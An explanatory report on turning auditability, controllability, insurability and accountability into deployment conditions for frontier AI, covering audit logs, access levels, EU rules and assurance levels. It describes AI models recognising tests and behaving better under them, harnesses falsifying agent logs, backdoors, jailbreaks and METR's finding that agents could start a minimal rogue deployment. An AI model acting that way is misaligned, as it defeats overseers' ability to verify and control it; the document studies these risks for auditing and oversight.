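# Defining and measuring the auditability, controllability and insurability of advanced AI systems

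## Making deployment depend on four properties

A deployment condition is a requirement that a company must show it has met before it may put an AI system to use. Airlines already need airworthiness certificates for their aircraft, and drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. Researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have proposed similar conditions for the most capable AI, and four properties recur in their proposals.

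A system is auditable to the extent that an independent party can use evidence to check claims about it or the company behind it. It is controllable to the extent that an authorised person or outside agent can observe, redirect, take over or stop it. It is insurable to the extent that insurers can price, pool and pay for the losses it may cause. Accountability concerns people. It means that an identified party must explain a decision and that others can make that party bear the consequences.

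The four terms come from different fields. Auditing began as the checking of a company's accounts by an outsider. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) apply the idea to AI, defining auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. In control engineering, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any starting state to any chosen one. A chatbot that any stranger could steer into any output would meet that definition, so AI policy also has to specify that the person supplying the inputs is authorised. Berliner set out the classical criteria for insurability in 1982, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces their later use on cyber, terrorism, pandemic and climate risk. Accountability, like auditing, started in book-keeping, and it entered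 general use only in the late twentieth century. In public administration, it means that officials must account for their conduct to a parliament, a court or the public.

The demand that AI meet all four properties seems to have no single author. The closest text is *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Aguirre asks for independent audits, guarantees of controllability, licences, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not anyone proves fault, but he leaves out insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) links audits to insurance and accountability, on the grounds that insurers need standardised risk data before they can cover AI developers. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) pairs auditability with accountability and calls auditability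 necessary but not sufficient for responsible use. The four-part demand therefore combines separate traditions that rely on different kinds of evidence, since auditors want records, engineers want to see the machine respond, and insurers want a history of losses.

### The parts of a condition

A property becomes a condition for deployment only when there is evidence for it, a threshold, a person or body that decides, and a consequence for failing. Nuclear regulation includes all of these. In the American rule that *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites, the property is a reactor design's resistance to core damage, and the threshold is an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The company supplies the analysis, the regulator judges it, and a design that fails does not get a licence.

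The condition weakens if one of these parts is missing, and sometimes it no longer constrains anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) centres on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that CAISI cannot block deployment, and that developers can release a model once a deadline passes even if CAISI has not finished. The requirement then constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI's staff can keep pace. The institute also warned about loose definitions, noting that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

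A complete risk threshold specifies the size of the harm, its probability, and what that probability is measured over, such as a year or a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft quantifies the harm but indicates its probability only with the word "imminently". *Affirmative safety* gives an example probability of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, but describes the harm only as "a major global security risk". It also gives no period for the probability, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a different rule from 1 in 100,000 per model.

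It also matters what exactly has to pass. A model is the neural network that comes out of training. A system is the model together with everything around it in use, which Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, writes as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

M stands for the model, D for the data used to build and run it, A for the actions it can take, H for the role of humans, C for the technical means of control and shutdown, and U for the intended use. If any of these changes, permission to deploy must be reconsidered, even if the model is the same. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, such as running code or making purchases, with little human direction. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in its own work or products. An audit of the developer's tests reveals little about the system's use in a hospital that has switched off the human review the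 developer assumed when testing.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, rule-makers usually define it by training compute, the number of basic arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

### Three proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets the most demanding conditions. It assigns a system to a tier by counting how many of three traits the system has to a high degree: autonomy (acting over many steps without much oversight), generality (handling many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what it does best). A separate compute limit also applies.

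| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong trait | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including attack tests with and without access to the model's internals |
| 2 | Two strong traits | Registration | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm stays below a set level |
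| 3 | All three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specification, including controllability and a kill-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

The national authorities in each country where people can use the system decide whether to approve it, so a worldwide product would need approval from all of them. The institute put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, in Tier 1 and OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2.

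Tier 3 is the hardest to satisfy, because a company would have to prove mathematically that its system will never resist being turned off. *Affirmative safety* divides such an argument into finding a statement whose truth would be evidence of safety and then proving that statement. The institute reasonably expects AI to take over much of the proving, but someone still has to define "resisting" mathematically for a large neural network. Until someone does, Tier 3 works as a broad ban. Under the institute's wording, an agent that completes long coding tasks unsupervised is strongly autonomous, and it belongs in Tier 3 if it also runs on a general model with expert-level skill.

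*Affirmative safety*, published a year earlier, is now mainly of historical interest, but it states more plainly than its successors that the burden of proof falls on developers. Regulators would list categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Its example limits range from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control. Evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internals or training, and from the company's security practices and emergency preparedness.

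One suggested test shows how demanding this would be. A developer is given 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs and must identify, from their internals alone, which ones follow instructions only while they infer that someone is paying attention. The developer isn't told how many there are. The paper acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Regulators would therefore have been asking for a probability that the evidence available in 2024 could hardly support.

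Even the nuclear precedent is unclear. The Future of Life Institute gives the American limit as a meltdown risk below one in a million a year, a hundred times stricter than the core-damage figure in *Affirmative safety*. The two figures may refer to different events, but a legislator who wanted to copy "the nuclear standard" would need to know which one to use.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, joined the call in June 2026. Anthropic had until then mostly asked for transparency, but Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. He pointed to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed security specialists. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that, if they fall short of high safety standards, "their release should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Under his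 proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The more detailed proposal in Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework* is milder. It would have developers regularly engage an independent evaluator to review their latest risk report, but it does not make every release wait for that review. An agency that finds a violation could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrects the fault, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options. One of its suggested safeguards would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an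 evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the risk. Sellers's headline, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, describes the essay more accurately than the framework.

Of the four properties, the framework is strongest on audits. It also partly addresses accountability, since each developer must name a responsible officer and compliance with federal rules would not shield it from state liability law. It treats control as a risk to test for and does not mention insurance. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for legislation. A day later, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside his company.

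### Where measurement goes wrong

Whichever property a regulator picks, three problems recur in measuring it.

A proxy may fail to track the property it stands for, and training compute is the standard example. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, so errors can enter at both steps. He also cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If dangerous capabilities followed the same curve, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ in about two and a half years and be just as dangerous. Anthropic accepts the point and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may be needed later. The other properties also have tempting proxies, such as a thick file of documents for auditability, a stop button for controllability and a signed policy for insurability.

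Another mistake is to treat an ordered grade as a quantity. Tier 2 is stricter than Tier 1, but there is no basis for calling it twice as dangerous. Arithmetic on grades can therefore mislead. Suppose system A has grade 1 for control and grade 4 for auditability, while system B has grade 3 for both. B has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But grades show only order, so the top grade could just as well be numbered 10. A would then have the higher average, 5.5 to 3, even though neither system had changed.

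Tying each grade to a measured frequency helps. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body that *Affirmative safety* cites, reserves "frequent" for failures with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 and "incredible" for those below 1 in 10 million. Its scale of consequences is cruder, because "catastrophic" covers any accident with multiple deaths, whether two or two million. This matters for AI because its critics worry about deaths in the millions.

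Finally, people game a measure once it has consequences for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Requirements can also misdirect effort when companies act in good faith. Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements, items that matter very little can take 95 percent of the compliance work while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules.

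Unlike a bridge or a boiler, an AI model may sometimes recognise a test environment. *Affirmative safety* already cited evidence of this in 2024. If a model behaves better under test, the measurement is unreliable even if everyone running the test is honest.

### Entrenchment and delay

Critics also complain that conditions of this kind protect the companies already at the top. Sellers quotes Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who saw Amodei's call as coming from a market leader that "wants to freeze the market". Sellers adds that Anthropic's existing internal rules closely resemble what it now wants governments to impose on everyone.

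The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. The proposals summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Penalties would grow with revenue. This protects start-ups but does less for a mid-sized challenger, which would take on the full set of duties just as it became a real competitor. An evaluator's fee is small, though, relative to a billion-dollar research budget. A size threshold also doesn't address who writes the tests, which is probably the larger risk to competition.

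The objection about delay is harder to answer. By Amodei's own figures, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, whereas AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four. An approval process as slow as the one for medicines would hold back a model until it was long obsolete, and people would lose whatever good it might have done. The Future of Life Institute replies that narrower, controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits, and cites protein folding, safer roads and cancer diagnosis. Those examples are fair, but they offer little to people whose work depends on a general assistant.

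Conditions might also speed adoption. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that hospitals, agencies and firms will buy more readily if they can rely on a shared independent assessment instead of each testing a model themselves. Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell Cyber told Sellers that mandatory audits would let insurers design clearer and more robust coverage. Cowbell, like Anthropic, has an interest in such rules, but his prediction can be checked against premiums and policy wordings.

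## What has to be in place before a system can be audited

Definitions of auditability differ in what the auditor must be able to examine. Verma and colleagues ask for independent assessment throughout a system's life. Their definition combines two older ideas: disclosing enough about an algorithm for outsiders to probe it, and "reviewability", which means keeping organised documentation and logs that show how people built and used the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines auditability more narrowly for agents, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a set of measurements, each with a threshold that depends on the deployment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the word to single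 claims.

Auditability is probably most useful as a deployment condition when it is assessed separately for each claim about the system. The same system can be auditable for one claim ("version 3 was live in May") but not for another ("the agent never acts without approval"), and a single grade for the whole system would hide that difference.

Transparency means that information about a system is available, and explainability means that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. Both help an auditor, but an audit can go ahead without either. A company can show its records to an auditor without making them public, and it can keep a full log of what a model did even if nobody can explain why the model did it.

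An evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tests. An auditor can use the score as evidence but still has to work out which conclusions it supports. Zhao illustrates this with CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that spot agents with more permissions than they need. A script reproduced the benchmark's output exactly. One method scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.601 obtained by flagging every agent. Across six data sources, the method's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. The share of results an outsider can reproduce is worth counting, but a perfectly reproducible result can still be weak evidence of safety in a new setting.

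### A claim that evidence can settle

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. The more precise-sounding "A person approves every external email" also fails, because it names no policy, period or record. Zhao's repaired version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the email was sent.

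The repaired claim is narrower than the original because it no longer covers emails without attachments. A company that writes its own claims can therefore make them testable by making them easy to meet. When the claims are a condition of deployment, the regulator should write them, or at least the minimum set.

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues wanted audit rules with two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. Zhao adds "undecidable", for cases where a necessary record is missing. If a claim covers all of an agent's actions, one proven violation is enough to contradict it. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied, so finding no violations is not enough. A regulator also has to decide in advance how to treat "undecidable", because companies would benefit from keeping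 poor records if it counted as a pass.

Two measures are easy to calculate: the share of a company's claims that specify all four elements, and the share of its policies for which an auditor can determine compliance from the records. The second can drop suddenly, because Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format omits a field that a policy depends on, an auditor cannot determine compliance with that policy, however many events the log contains.

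### Records that someone else can check

Nian and colleagues measure the completeness of an agent's log in several ways. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions, such as payments, file changes and approvals, that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of required fields kept for each recorded action. A log that records a database query but omits what the agent asked and what came back has good coverage but poor fidelity. Another measure is whether the log covers the different phases of the work. If an agent tries to send an email, is blocked, and gets approval after rewording it, an auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent worked around a block.

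The Singapore document divides logging between developers and deployers. Developers build logs that record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers configure the logs for their own setting and protect them from tampering.

An audit also requires records of the company's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable product. Investigators need to know which model version was live, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. In many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The paper proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same log as technical events, and making the log tamper-evident.

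1. When something happens, such as a model update, software writes an entry with the time, the actor, the model and deployment concerned, and the details.
2. The software computes a hash of the entry together with the previous entry's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. For entry *i* with content eᵢ, the fingerprint is hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word.
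3. An auditor later recomputes every hash in order. The first mismatch marks where someone altered or removed an entry.
4. In stronger versions, each writer adds a digital signature, and an outside party keeps a copy of a recent hash as a checkpoint.

Without the checkpoint, whoever controls the log and its keys can change an old entry and recompute everything after it, or delete the latest entries, and the remaining chain will still pass verification.

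Recording an agent's actions need not slow it down much. A program called Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them and writes signed, chained records. Nian and colleagues report that it adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

A more serious problem is that a hash chain protects an entry only after it has been written. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that carries out its tool calls and usually also writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain verified every time. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log. Logs can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one company's model, the log from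 SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted tool calls that the model had made.

Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and tested whether careful readers would notice. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49 percent of the alterations, and panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 percent. Comparing the log with a second record worked far better. The researchers recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed, all from outside the harness, and checked this record against the harness's own log in both directions. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers widened their list of exceptions. All the runs were coding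 tasks of seven minutes or less, so the method still needs testing on agents that work for days.

These results weaken the scale for log integrity that Nian and colleagues propose, because a log with the highest rating can still be false. The scale rises from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. A better measure might be the share of important actions that a second party records independently. A bank records payments, for example, and a mail server records emails, regardless of what the agent's log contains.

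### What the auditor may see

An auditor needs access to the model to learn how a system would behave, because logs only record what it has already done. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access, each suited to different claims.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims it can support | Claims it leaves open |
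|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The system gives these answers to these inputs, or makes more errors for one group than another | No untested input triggers harmful behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, or permission to train the model further without filters | The model can or cannot easily regain an ability that its safety training suppressed | No harmful behaviour lies hidden in the parts the auditor can't inspect |
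| White-box | Full internals, including activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients (how outputs respond to small changes) | Attacks that exploit the internals succeed or fail; a known internal pattern is present or absent | No harmful behaviour exists at all; the deployer uses the model as described |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives direct evidence about the system and works for any type of model. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this minimum. *Expanding External Access* cites it for the point that black-box methods are unreliable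 at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

The COMPAS case shows what outsiders can and cannot learn about a system without seeing its internals. American courts use COMPAS, a program with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants went on to do. According to Verma and colleagues, they found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed that this was bias, and nobody outside it could examine the formula to see how it produced the difference.

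An auditor with full access to a model still cannot tell from it whether managers ignored a failed test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends letting auditors interview staff and see governance records and details of training, as well as model internals. It recommends more access when the audit is meant to provide more confidence. A separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, grades that confidence.

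Developers object that deep access endangers trade secrets and security, and they are partly right. *Expanding External Access* acknowledges that evaluators with grey-box access could work out details of a model's architecture, and each additional person with access to model weights adds a route for theft. But companies can also abuse this argument. Verma and colleagues note that some may deliberately obscure their processes and cite trade secrets to keep auditors out.

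*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several ways to protect confidential information during an audit. A few members of the audit team can inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system can analyse or summarise data that is too sensitive to share. The company's board can receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. Ojewale and colleagues also propose signed pointers, where a company publishes the hash of a confidential record and a few harmless details so that an auditor can later confirm that the record hasn't changed.

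On-site inspection is the most convincing of these because auditors can examine the actual model without its weights leaving the company. A signed pointer shows that a document hasn't changed, but not that it was ever accurate. AI summaries have a similar weakness if the developer controls the AI that writes them, since the auditor would again depend on the developer's account. Secrecy therefore seems to justify controlling where and how auditors work, but not excluding them.

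### An independent auditor and the right system

A company's own audit team can find faults early, but outsiders rarely see its results and have little reason to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor. Independence is hard to score directly, but a regulator could measure the share of an auditor's income from the company it audits, and the share of its reports that it could publish without that company's consent.

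The auditor must also confirm that the audited system is the one in use. Zhao would check that the model, the tools it can call and each control around it, such as an approval step, have the same identifiers in the run records as in the documentation. The share of runs in which all the identifiers match is a simple measure of this. Checking only the model would not reveal that a deployer had switched off the approval step. NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted documentation guidance for models and datasets but left whole systems to future work. A match can also go out of date, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

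### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which describes how the provider designed and tested the system. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 18 and 19 set how long providers must keep the documents and the logs. An auditor needs the documentation to see what the provider intended and the logs to see what happened. According to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*, providers must generally keep logs for at least six months, and records reconstructed afterwards do not count. Six months is short for harms that surface slowly, such as bias in a hiring tool.

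None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and migration must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, and the Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller companies. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so the developer of a chatbot's underlying model already has duties. But an employer that uses the model to rank job applicants doesn't yet have to keep logs under the Act.

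Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. The logging standard will be important because Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them, so a log written only by the harness might satisfy the article.

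### A refund to the wrong customer

An agent that handles a shop's refunds would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, but it is a good test of the parts described so far. Suppose the shop's policy requires an employee to approve each refund over €100 in advance and to name the account, the order and the amount in the approval. Two customers are called Ana Costa. The one with account 4471 asks for €240 back on a faulty chair, but the agent pays account 4417. The shop claims every refund in May met its policy.

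With full logs, the auditor starts from the payment provider's record, which the agent cannot edit. It shows €240 going to account 4417. The agent's log shows a search for "Ana Costa", the two accounts it returned, and the agent's choice of the wrong one. The auditor then checks the approval, which a separate server recorded. If the approval names account 4471, the agent paid an account that nobody had approved, and the shop's claim about May is false. If it names 4417, the refund met the policy, and an employee approved the agent's mistake. The remedy in the first case is a payment system that rejects any refund without a matching approval, and in the second, an approval screen that shows the employee more than a name.

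Now suppose the logs are incomplete. The agent took five relevant actions: it searched for the customer, read the order, requested approval, paid, and sent a confirmation. The log should record the inputs, result and time of each action. It has no entry for the approval request, and the approval server has lost its records for that afternoon. The log has one of the three fields for the search, two each for reading the order and paying, and all three for the confirmation.

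Action coverage = 4/5 = 80%

Record fidelity = (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/12 ≈ 67%

Both figures look acceptable, but the auditor can't decide whether the refund met the policy, because the account named in the approval is missing from the record. The payment provider's record still proves that the money went to the wrong person. The auditor should mark compliance with the policy as "undecidable", because a missing record doesn't show that approval was never given, and should report the lost log as a separate failure.

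Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes, so even full logs don't show why the agent picked the wrong account. The agent's written reasoning may offer a clue, but it is a self-report. A better test is to rerun the request many times, swapping the order of the two accounts, to see whether the agent just picks the last one listed. Black-box access is enough for this, but the rerun needs the same model version, prompts and tools, which a shop that has since updated its agent may no longer have.

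## Grading how much an audit can establish

Good records and deep access let an auditor check a claim, but anyone relying on the audit still needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit of a leading developer carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Accountants make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. The top AAL draws on arms control, where inspectors must assume that the other side may cheat.

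### The four levels

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors also see the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Mostly black-box, to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box, to key systems; safety cases, incident records, samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | White-box, to all models; all relevant staff and safety communications; authority to examine anything | Full access for several independently chosen teams; inspections of sites at short notice |
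| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attack testing; document review | Rerunning some of the company's own tests; extensive attack testing; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Automatic monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
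| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers of the checks |
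| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Feasible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the two later dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the areas examined are typical of the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit depends only on the monitoring working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if a rich and determined company uses every opportunity to cheat.

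When deployment depends on an audit, a company that could lose a product launch has a reason to hide bad news. An AAL-2 audit can catch a careless company but probably not a dishonest one. *Frontier AI Auditing* judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. It recommended AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but acknowledged that some other fields would not count an AAL-1 exercise as an audit.

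One weakness of the scale is that each level combines time, access, methods and the auditor's independence. An audit can reach AAL-3 on access but only AAL-1 on time, and a single grade would hide the difference. To avoid this, a regulator could grade each part separately and use the lowest grade as the overall grade.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor who tests a model carefully and reports the result accurately can still mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion by judging the whole from one part alone.

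An audit can miss risks in several ways. The auditor may examine only the flagship product while staff use an internal version with broader permissions ("portfolio blindness"). The developer may change a filter, prompt or tool after the test, so the same model behaves differently in use ("configuration drift"). Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one chat but helps someone who splits the task across several chats. A company may also secure its public interface but protect its model weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

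To avoid these errors, lead auditors would examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because even an undisclosed training run uses chips. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has moved in the same direction. Its June progress report explains why periodic assessments of a whole company look more promising than tests of a single model at release (METR, 2026).

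A finding also expires when the system or company it describes changes, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more frequent checks on whatever changes faster. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software should continuously monitor settings and the public interface's behaviour for changes.

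Automatic expiry works only for assumptions that somebody monitors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which the company failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic then had to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk. An auditor who had relied on those filters would have been wrong during that time, and an expiry rule would not have helped, because nobody knew that an assumption had failed.

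### How the forecasts have fared

METR's tests of two Anthropic models show what an engagement at about AAL-1 can yield. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without building harder tasks. Drawing on wider evidence, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

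In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. Auditors can rely on the company this much in an AAL-1 audit, which is why such an audit can establish so little.

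AAL-2 was forecast for early to mid-2026. The closest thing to it in that period was probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but could not have made it highly robust. The pilot covered internal use, which a test of a public product would miss, but not the risk that agents might undermine human control indirectly.

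Deeper access followed in the autumn. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that in September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

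Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports more of the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but because of the redactions, readers have to take much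 of the reasoning on trust.

Even so, the access changed what outsiders could learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said publicly that its research had sped up a lot but by less than a factor of two, while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

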